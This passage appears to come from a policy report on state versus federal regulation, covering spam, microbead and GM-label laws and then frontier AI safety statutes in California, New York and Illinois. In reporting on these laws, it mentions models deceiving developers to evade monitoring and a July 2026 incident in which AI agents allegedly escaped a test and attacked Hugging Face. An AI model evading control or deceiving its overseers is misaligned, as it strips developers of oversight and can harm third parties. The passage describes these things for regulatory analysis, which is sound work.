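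In 2022 the board of California's privacy agency told staff to oppose any federal bill that would override Californians' rights under the state law, LaCasse reports, and in 2026 the agency joined 18 state attorneys general in opposing the SECURE Data Act. California also has 52 of the 435 seats in the House. In 1967 its delegation used its votes to win a waiver for the state's car emission standards. The sponsors of the 2022 bill offered a smaller concession, which would have let the state agency enforce the federal law but would not have let California set stricter rules.

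### Did state laws fill a gap or keep it open?

Kohler treats the privacy laws as an example of states acting where Congress had been slow, and Adams (2020), in *The Federalist Regulation of Privacy*, similarly describes states as following California in stepping in. The history before 2018 supports them. Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law, even though no state had one that could obstruct it and Europe had regulated personal data for more than two decades. California's act may have prompted Congress to try harder. Waldman (2021), in *The New Privacy Law*, counted eleven comprehensive proposals in Congress in roughly the first three years after the act passed.

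California's law, though, gave powerful members of Congress a reason to block a national one. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some federal bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states opposed preemption. Goodloe suggested the earlier bills may have had an easier path because fewer states had laws then. Only five did when the House committee voted 53 to 2 in 2022.

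This resistance should come mainly from states whose laws are stricter than the federal proposal, and California's was the most important of those in 2022. The number of state laws is a poor measure of it, because most follow Virginia's model and residents of those states would have gained rights under the 2022 bill. Business opposition is another possible cause. Alvarez argues that companies fought federal bills that would have given them uniform rules, and so helped create the patchwork they complain about. If she is right, many companies preferred a set of fairly mild state laws to a federal law that let individuals sue them.

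Votes by individual members would help separate these explanations. If state laws block federal action, members from states with strict laws should oppose a ceiling more often than members of the same party from other states, and some should change position after their own state acts. The two committee votes against the 2022 bill, from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, fit this prediction. But other California Democrats on the committee voted for the bill, and without a floor vote there is no record of how the rest of the delegation would have voted.

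A bill that exempted California would be a clearer test of whether the state's law blocked a federal one, but no such bill has reached a vote. If it passed, California's law had probably been a main obstacle. If it still failed over private suits, Congress would probably have deadlocked even without state laws. On present evidence, state laws cannot explain why Congress had no privacy statute in 2018, but California's law does help explain why the House did not vote on one in 2022. The dispute over private suits would have existed with or without California's law.

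The next Congress may provide better evidence. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again. If he revives the 2022 bargain, California's members will have to decide whether to accept a federal ceiling on state rules from their own party, and Republicans whether to allow private suits in exchange for uniform rules.

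## Spam, plastic microbeads and GM food labels: three quick federal laws

Congress overrode most of California's 2003 spam law before it took effect, whereas it has still not replaced the state's 2018 privacy law. It also passed federal laws on plastic microbeads and GM food labels within about two years of the first state microbead bans and Vermont's labeling law. The affected companies supported a national rule in all three cases. The federal rule was weaker than the strictest state law for spam and GM labels, but not for microbeads.

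### State spam laws and California's ban

Spam is unsolicited commercial email, usually sent in bulk. Each extra message costs the sender almost nothing, but recipients and internet providers have to store, filter and delete it. In 1997 Nevada became the first state to pass a law against spam. By 2003 the state required advertisers to begin the subject line with "ADV" or "ADVERTISEMENT", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Laws Fail to Suppress Spam* (2003).

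Thirty-six states had spam laws by the start of 2004, according to Ford (2005), in *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*. Many of them combined several requirements:

- 32 states banned some form of deception, such as a forged return address or a misleading subject line.
- 22 required a label in the subject line, in some cases only for adult material.
- 21 required senders to let people opt out of further messages.
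- 15 required contact details for the sender.
- Two, Delaware and California, had an opt-in rule, under which advertisers needed a person's consent before sending anything.

Delaware adopted its opt-in rule first, but by July 2003 it had not successfully prosecuted any spammers. California's version was a bigger threat to marketers because it covered about 12% of the country's population and let recipients sue. State senator Debra Bowen, who had written California's 1998 opt-out law, proposed the opt-in rule early in 2003. The Direct Marketing Association (DMA), Microsoft and America Online opposed her bill, and the Assembly defeated it. Most of its provisions then went into another bill, SB 186, according to ClickZ's *California Senator Slams 'Can Spam'*.

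California's governor signed SB 186 on September 23, 2003, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. The *California Business and Professions Code* (California Legislature, 2003) bans unsolicited advertising sent from California or to a Californian's email address, unless the recipient has agreed to it or already has a business relationship with the advertiser. Because spammers are hard to trace, the ban also covers the businesses whose products they advertise. Recipients could claim $1,000 per message, up to $1 million for each mailing. These amounts fell to $100 and $100,000 for a business that had taken reasonable care to prevent violations.

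Suppose a shoe shop in Nevada bought a list of 10,000 email addresses and sent an advertisement to all of them, including 1,200 belonging to Californians. At $1,000 each, their claims would have totaled $1.2 million, so the shop would have faced the $1 million maximum. It could not reliably have left Californians off the list, because an email address does not show where its owner lives.

### Marketers turn to Congress

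The DMA, the main trade group for direct marketers, opposed federal spam bills until October 2002. According to *Spam Law Foe Reverses Direction* (Mark, 2002), it changed its position because its members' advertisements were getting lost among the junk and 26 states already had spam laws. The DMA wanted a single federal law, without private suits, to replace the state laws. It began campaigning for one 11 months before California passed SB 186.

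California's law made federal legislation urgent for advertisers. In October 2003 the DMA said it was working for a federal law that would preempt SB 186, according to beSpacific's *Marketing Association Seeks To Preempt CA Privacy Law*. It was also discussing amendments with the California bill's sponsor, and another industry coalition was considering a lawsuit. In November the DMA and two other advertising groups published an open letter urging Congress to avert "a crisis that will bring legitimate electronic commerce to a screeching halt". They complained about inconsistent state laws, but also feared frivolous lawsuits and a ban on ad-funded newsletters (Parker 2003, *Ad Groups Urge Congress To Pass Anti-Spam Law*). A national law as strict as California's would have resolved only the inconsistency.

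The Senate unanimously passed a bill in October, and the House passed an amended version in November. President George W. Bush signed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM, on December 16. That was 12 weeks after California's governor signed SB 186, but six years after Nevada's first spam law.

Not everyone who supported the act liked its preemption. John Dingell, whose 1967 amendment would have weakened California's power over car emissions, told the House that overriding stronger state laws was "regrettable", as was the lack of private suits (Congressional Record's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act of 2003* (2003)). The National Association of Attorneys General opposed the bill as too weak. Among California's Democrats, Zoe Lofgren would not vote for the bill because it overrode her state's law (ClickZ's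 *Lawmakers*), but Anna Eshoo, who later voted against the 2022 privacy bill in committee, supported it.

### What CAN-SPAM required and preempted

| | California's SB 186 | Federal CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Opt-in: no unsolicited advertising without consent or an existing business relationship | Opt-out: senders must stop within 10 business days of a request |
| Content of messages | No false headers or misleading subject lines | The same, plus a postal address, a working way to opt out and clear identification as advertising |
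| Who can sue | Recipients, email providers and the state attorney general | Federal agencies, state officials and internet providers |
| Damages per message | $1,000 for unsolicited advertising | Up to $250 in state suits; up to $100 for false headers and $25 for other violations in providers' suits |

Under the federal act, the shoe shop could legally email all 10,000 people if its message met the content rules, but it would have to stop emailing anyone who asked it to. Courts can triple the damages for willful violations, and the act added prison terms of up to five years for the worst kinds of email fraud.

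U.S. Congress' *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003) justifies preemption on the ground that businesses could not tell which state's rules applied to an email address. The act overrides state laws written specifically to govern commercial email, which ended the state opt-in, opt-out and labeling rules. A savings clause preserves state bans on "falsity or deception" in commercial email, along with general laws on matters such as trespass, contracts and fraud.

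It was less clear whether states could still let recipients sue over deceptive messages. Ford argues that they could, because the preemption clause limits what states may prohibit, not how they enforce the prohibitions that survive. But Representative James Sensenbrenner had told the House that Congress did not intend to hand enforcement to "the plaintiff's bar". In 2004 California amended its law to let recipients claim $1,000 for each deceptive advertisement, which kept private suits for part of what SB 186 had covered.

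### What happened to spam

Spam did not fall when the CAN-SPAM Act took effect. In the first week, it made up a record 84.9% of the email handled by the filtering company Postini, while its share at Brightmail, another filtering company, held steady at about 60%. The share of spam that complied with the act never rose above 7%, even in the first year, and stayed below 1% in 2006, according to figures from the email security company MX Logic reported in InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

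The FTC was more positive in a 2005 report to Congress. It found that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003 and credited law enforcement with deterring some spammers. But the FTC also gave much of the credit to better filters, as Out-Law, a legal news service, noted. Filters can keep spam out of inboxes without reducing the amount sent.

Later research found little effect from the statute itself. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found no observable change in the amount of spam, including spam sent from within the United States. Compliance did not change for two of the three requirements studied and fell for the third. An analysis of 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013, published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015), found no obvious change in volume when the act began or when the FTC added rules in 2008. However, its monthly data on prosecutions,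 fines and detentions suggested that enforcement deterred some spam.

These results do not show that California's ban would have worked better. Many spammers hid their identities or operated abroad, which would have made an opt-in rule hard to enforce too. California's best chance was probably to pursue the advertisers, because sellers have to collect payment. Congress preempted the ban before it took effect, so nobody found out whether thousands of private suits would have changed advertisers' behavior.

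### Microbeads: a strict ban that industry accepted

Plastic microbeads are particles less than five millimeters across that manufacturers added to face scrubs, body washes and toothpaste. People rinsed them down the drain, and some passed through sewage treatment into rivers and lakes. Researchers who sampled the Great Lakes in 2012 found large numbers of microbeads.

Illinois passed the first state ban in June 2014, on terms that suited the industry fairly well. Large manufacturers such as Unilever and Johnson & Johnson had already promised to phase out microbeads, and the law gave companies until the end of 2017 to stop making most of the products. It also exempted biodegradable plastic without defining "biodegradable". Environmental groups saw this as a loophole, because a plastic that breaks down in an industrial composter may last for years in cold water.

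Several states followed Illinois's model in 2015, but California's ban, signed that October, had no exception for biodegradable plastic. Companies that had planned to switch to it would have needed another substitute in California.

Representatives Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Fred Upton, a Republican, introduced a federal bill in March 2015, before California acted. The industry's trade group, the Personal Care Products Council, supported a national ban. In December, both chambers passed the bill without a recorded vote, and President Obama signed the Microbead-Free Waters Act on December 28.

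| | Illinois (2014) | California (2015) | Federal act (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic covered | Non-biodegradable only | All plastic | All plastic |
| End of manufacture | December 31, 2017 | No separate date | July 1, 2017 |
| End of sale | December 31, 2018 | January 1, 2020 | July 1, 2018, for shipment between states |

The table gives the dates for ordinary cosmetics. The Illinois and federal laws allowed an extra year for products that are also nonprescription drugs, such as some acne washes and toothpastes.

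The federal act preempts state restrictions on microbeads in rinse-off cosmetics unless they are identical to its own. This closed Illinois's loophole nationwide, and the federal ban started earlier than California's. States can still regulate plastic particles in other products, such as household cleaners. Companies gave up little beyond what they had already promised, and no longer had to follow different state definitions and dates.

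### GM food labels: Vermont's deadline

Most corn, soybeans and sugar beets grown in the United States are genetically modified, so a large share of packaged food contains ingredients made from them. In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring manufacturers to label such food from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine already had labeling laws, but they would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. About half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins.

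Manufacturers feared that shoppers would read the label as a warning. They had a reasonable argument, since experts broadly agreed that GM foods posed no additional risk. Supporters replied that people were entitled to know how companies made their food, whether or not it was dangerous. The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups sued Vermont in June 2014, but a federal judge refused to suspend the labeling requirement in April 2015.

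The industry had more success in Congress, although it did not get its first choice. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have overridden state labeling laws and made federal labels voluntary. In March 2016 the bill's supporters failed to get the 60 votes they needed in the Senate. Two days later General Mills announced it would label its products nationwide, because making separate packages for Vermont would cost too much. Campbell Soup had decided in January to support mandatory federal labels.

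Food companies had begun changing their packaging across the country to meet Vermont's deadline for GM labels before Congress agreed on a federal rule. Vermont had only about 625,000 people, so the California Effect evidently does not always require a large market. Printing a few extra words on every package costs little, while keeping separate stock for one small state can be expensive.

In June the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Republican Pat Roberts and Democrat Debbie Stabenow, agreed on a compromise that required companies to disclose GM ingredients but let them do so without printing the disclosure in words. Congress passed it in July, and Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

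| | Vermont's law | Federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Form of disclosure | Words on the package, such as "produced with genetic engineering" | Words, a symbol or a digital link that shoppers scan, at the company's choice |
| Compulsory from | July 1, 2016 | January 1, 2022, under the Department of Agriculture's rules |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 a day for each product | No federal fines; the department can audit companies and publish the results |

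The act preempted state labeling laws immediately but gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the federal rules. The department issued them in December 2018 and gave companies three more years to comply, so for more than five years manufacturers had no enforceable duty under state or federal law to label GM food. The rules also excluded refined foods, such as sugar and oil, in which tests could not detect modified genetic material. A federal appeals court ruled this exclusion unlawful in 2025.

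Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the food industry worried more about the information Vermont's label would give shoppers, and about other states copying it, than about one state having an unusual rule. The industry's first proposal supports their argument, because if companies had objected only to inconsistent labels, they could have asked Congress to require Vermont's label everywhere.

### Deadlines, cheap substitutes and industry support

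A state deadline gave Congress a reason to act quickly on spam and GM food labels. Deadlines explain the microbead law less well, because Illinois's first deadline was still two years away when Obama signed the federal ban. But manufacturers needed time to change their formulas, so they had to know soon whether biodegradable plastic would be legal. A deadline alone is not enough to make Congress act, since California's privacy law took effect in 2020 without a federal law to replace it.

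Congress could also replace the state laws with federal rules that companies could afford. Marketers could keep sending unsolicited email, and food companies could put the information behind a digital link. Even a strict ban on microbeads cost companies little, because they had already begun to replace the beads. The 2022 and 2024 privacy bills, by contrast, would have exposed companies to private lawsuits that could cost far more than following several mild state laws.

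In each case the main trade groups wanted uniform national rules, though their members disagreed on some points. Campbell accepted mandatory labels while other food companies still wanted voluntary ones, but both sides wanted to replace Vermont's law. Internet providers had their own reasons to support a spam law, since they paid to carry and filter the messages, and CAN-SPAM allowed them, but not their customers, to sue spammers.

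## Frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. These laws deal mainly with disasters that have not happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas spam and microbeads were already widespread when states began to regulate them. The interval between state and federal action on this risk began on September 29, 2025, when California's governor signed Senate Bill (SB) 53, and was still open in early December 2026, a little over 14 months later.

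### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) if the computing cost at least $100 million. It also covered modified versions of such models if the modification took at least 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million.

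*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes a bill that went further than European law. The bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch") and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

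Industry strongly opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This reasonable criticism can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold and a revenue test that spares smaller companies most of its duties. The new law differed from SB 1047 much more in what it required of developers than in which models it covered.

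Newsom commissioned a group of experts to suggest another approach. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and also recommended whistleblower protection and testing by independent evaluators. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The final act adopted key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the act's opening findings cite the expert group. The July version of SB 53 included a duty to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

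### What SB 53 requires

The act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

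The act is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
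- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from using a model inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

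SB 53 leaves each developer to decide, in its own framework, how dangerous a model may be and when to hold one back. The act makes it a violation for a developer to break those rules. Legislators noted in the findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the main change was that the state could now penalize them for not following their frameworks.

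All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
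- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

Employees who work on these risks may report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

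The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about incidents. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do either, though the company's employees could still sue over retaliation.

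### New York rewrites its own law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The version passed in June looked more like SB 1047. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

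Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

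New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one that uses California's definitions almost word for word. It also borrows from California's findings. Both legislatures declared that their own state was "leading the world" in AI and looked forward to advances in wildfire forecasting.

New York kept or added several provisions of its own. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement that names its main owners, and it must pay a share of the cost of running the program. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add reporting requirements by regulation, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the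 legislature. New York's act has no whistleblower section because legislators removed the one in an earlier version of the bill.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the legislature in May 2026 and became law in July. It follows the California text closely but takes its 72-hour deadline and company filings from New York's law. Its main addition is a yearly audit starting in 2028.

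The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

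The audit measures compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. It should still make concealment harder than in California and New York, where outsiders must rely largely on what a company chooses to publish and on employees willing to speak up.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Company filings from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
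| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same | Same |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
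| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company filing and fees | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

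New York and Illinois can also charge a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing. Neither state lets members of the public sue over violations, which avoids the dispute over private lawsuits that helped defeat the federal privacy bills. California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from writing frontier AI rules, much as California did for breach notification in 2002.

### How the federal deference clauses work

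A federal deference clause lets a company satisfy part or all of a state law by meeting an equivalent federal standard. All three laws have one. It differs from preemption because the state decides whether the federal standard is good enough, and can change its mind if the standard weakens. The process has four steps:

1. A federal agency or Congress issues a law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents.
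2. The state agency checks that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's and, if so, designates it.
3. A developer declares to the state that it will comply by following the designated standard.
4. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting the state's, and failing to meet it is a violation of state law.

A federal guidance document qualifies, even though guidance is usually voluntary. A developer that chose this route would therefore make that guidance a duty that a state attorney general could enforce, at least until the developer withdrew its declaration.

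The clauses differ in how much state law a federal standard can replace. In California and New York, it can replace only the rules on incident reporting, so a company would still have to meet the state's other requirements, including the one for a framework. New York also requires the company to send it copies of the federal reports when it files them. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also reduced catastrophic risk to a similar degree and required equivalent independent audits.

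If a federal agency issued guidance asking developers to report incidents within ten days, California could designate it as a substitute for its own rule, because ten days is stricter than the state's 15-day deadline. New York could hardly call it equivalent to its 72-hour deadline. If the agency shortened the deadline to 48 hours, New York could accept the guidance too, and a developer could send one report to the agency with a copy to New York. Illinois would still refuse because the guidance did not require audits. A federal program that only tested models before release would not qualify in any of the three states.

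These clauses would do little for a company that wants one national rule, since two of them leave most state duties in place. But they do address the practical problem of having to describe the same emergency to several governments at once. The Illinois clause also sets out what the state would want from Congress in return for deferring to federal law.

### Disputes over compliance in 2026

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have used them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s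 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

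Whichever side is right about the model, the dispute shows that fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing what a framework must discuss and by banning misleading statements about compliance. New York's law is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail". An Illinois audit would have been more useful here, because the auditor could have read OpenAI's internal records and would have had to say whether the company had complied.

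Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The American Enterprise Institute is more favorable in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The two views are compatible, since a law can require very little and still be a sensible first step.

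The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was meanwhile hiring people with AI expertise for a new oversight program. His largest known case against a frontier developer stems from a July 2026 incident in which, the state alleges, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

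Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

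It is unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack like this under SB 53. A cyberattack can be serious without hurting anyone, but two of the four kinds of reportable incident require death or injury. A third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers deception of the developer, but lawyers could argue over whether agents that escaped from a test had deceived anyone, and whether the test was designed to provoke such behavior. New York and Illinois copied the definition of a reportable incident, so the same uncertainty will apply there.

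The public has seen little of what companies report to the state because the law keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidential. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, with identifying details removed, are due from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

### Bills in other states

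CSIS also examined frontier AI bills in Massachusetts and Michigan, both at an early stage in June 2026. The Massachusetts bill largely follows SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a different kind of law, aimed at discrimination by automated decision systems.

Michigan's bill would require outside audits, as Illinois does, but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would also set coverage by spending instead of operations. It would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. That might bring in cheap but capable models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which would partly address Newsom's objection to SB 1047. CSIS warns that legislators might drop the lower threshold, as New York's did.

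### Experiment or copy?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York quickly followed this blueprint when it rewrote its own legislation, which Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the "Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*. CSIS instead describes the states as laboratories that have tried several approaches, of which only the modest ones became law.

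The description of states as laboratories fits the bills better than the statutes. Legislators proposed kill switches, customer checks for computing companies and special rules for distilled models, but dropped them before anyone could find out whether they worked. That process tested political support for the proposals. The three laws that passed have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophe, and they list nearly the same ten subjects for a framework.

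Copying explains only some of the similarity. CSIS points out that a small group of companies, researchers and advocacy organizations took part in most of these debates in the United States and Europe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also published a proposal for a transparency law while the states were debating their bills. States drawing on the same advice would probably have passed similar laws without copying each other, but they probably would not have written the same sentence about wildfires.

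These laws also spread differently from consumer privacy laws, for which most states took California's idea but chose Virginia's weaker terms. New York and Illinois started from California's text and mostly made it stricter, with faster reporting, higher penalties for repeat violations and, in Illinois, audits. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, which fits the finding that states now tend to copy others run by the same party. The Illinois bill had sponsors from both parties, though, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

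Legislators could still learn from the remaining differences between the laws, but not by comparing outcomes between states. Economists could study breach notification laws that way, but the same few AI developers sell the same models in all three states. If Illinois's audits make a developer more careful, people in California will benefit just as much. Catastrophes are also too rare for useful statistical comparisons.

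It should be easier to learn how well each procedure works:

- **Reporting deadlines.** A developer that operates in all three states will have to report the same incident within 72 hours in two of them and within 15 days in California. Officials could compare the reports to see whether the early ones contain enough to act on, or whether companies spend the first three days writing to regulators instead of fixing the problem.
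- **Audits.** From 2028, auditors may find violations that companies had not disclosed. If they find many, that would be good evidence that self-reporting is inadequate. If they find none, the companies may be complying, or the audits may be too gentle, so someone would need to check the auditors' work.
- **Agency powers.** New York's financial regulator can add reporting duties without a new statute. If it does so while California's legislature is still considering recommendations, that would be evidence for giving agencies more discretion.

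Most of this depends on information that companies give to the states in confidence. Officials would have to share it with each other, which all three laws allow to some degree. They would also have to publish more than totals for anyone else to learn from it.

Audit reports are the main exception because developers have to publish them, even if in redacted form. California's attorney general could use an Illinois audit as a lead, since a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law in both states. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore help California enforce its own law, even though California's legislature dropped such a requirement in 2025.

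## Federal responses to state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI began before California passed the first frontier safety law. In 2025 Republicans twice tried to block state AI laws through larger bills that Congress was expected to pass. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge the laws. In 2026 members of both parties began drafting bills that would override some state laws and put federal duties on developers. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

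### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

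On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that linked the ten-year moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium, as did a group of parents whose children had died after being harmed online.

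Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days and sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Republican Susan Collins. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 in the morning on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* identifies Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted no.

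Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the proposal. If only Tillis voted no, Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, presumably because he knew it had already failed. Blackburn herself later proposed a national AI framework. The governors' letter and the collapse of the compromise are better evidence of Republican opposition.

### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time by seeking to add it to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach proposals that might not pass alone. Cruz told Fox News that the White House was now "driving" the effort.

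Republican leaders dropped the proposal from the defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The same article describes a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the main groups opposing preemption, was funded by donors concerned about AI safety. It supported state laws because it expected them to pass faster than federal ones.

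### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, directs federal officials to act against state laws in several ways:

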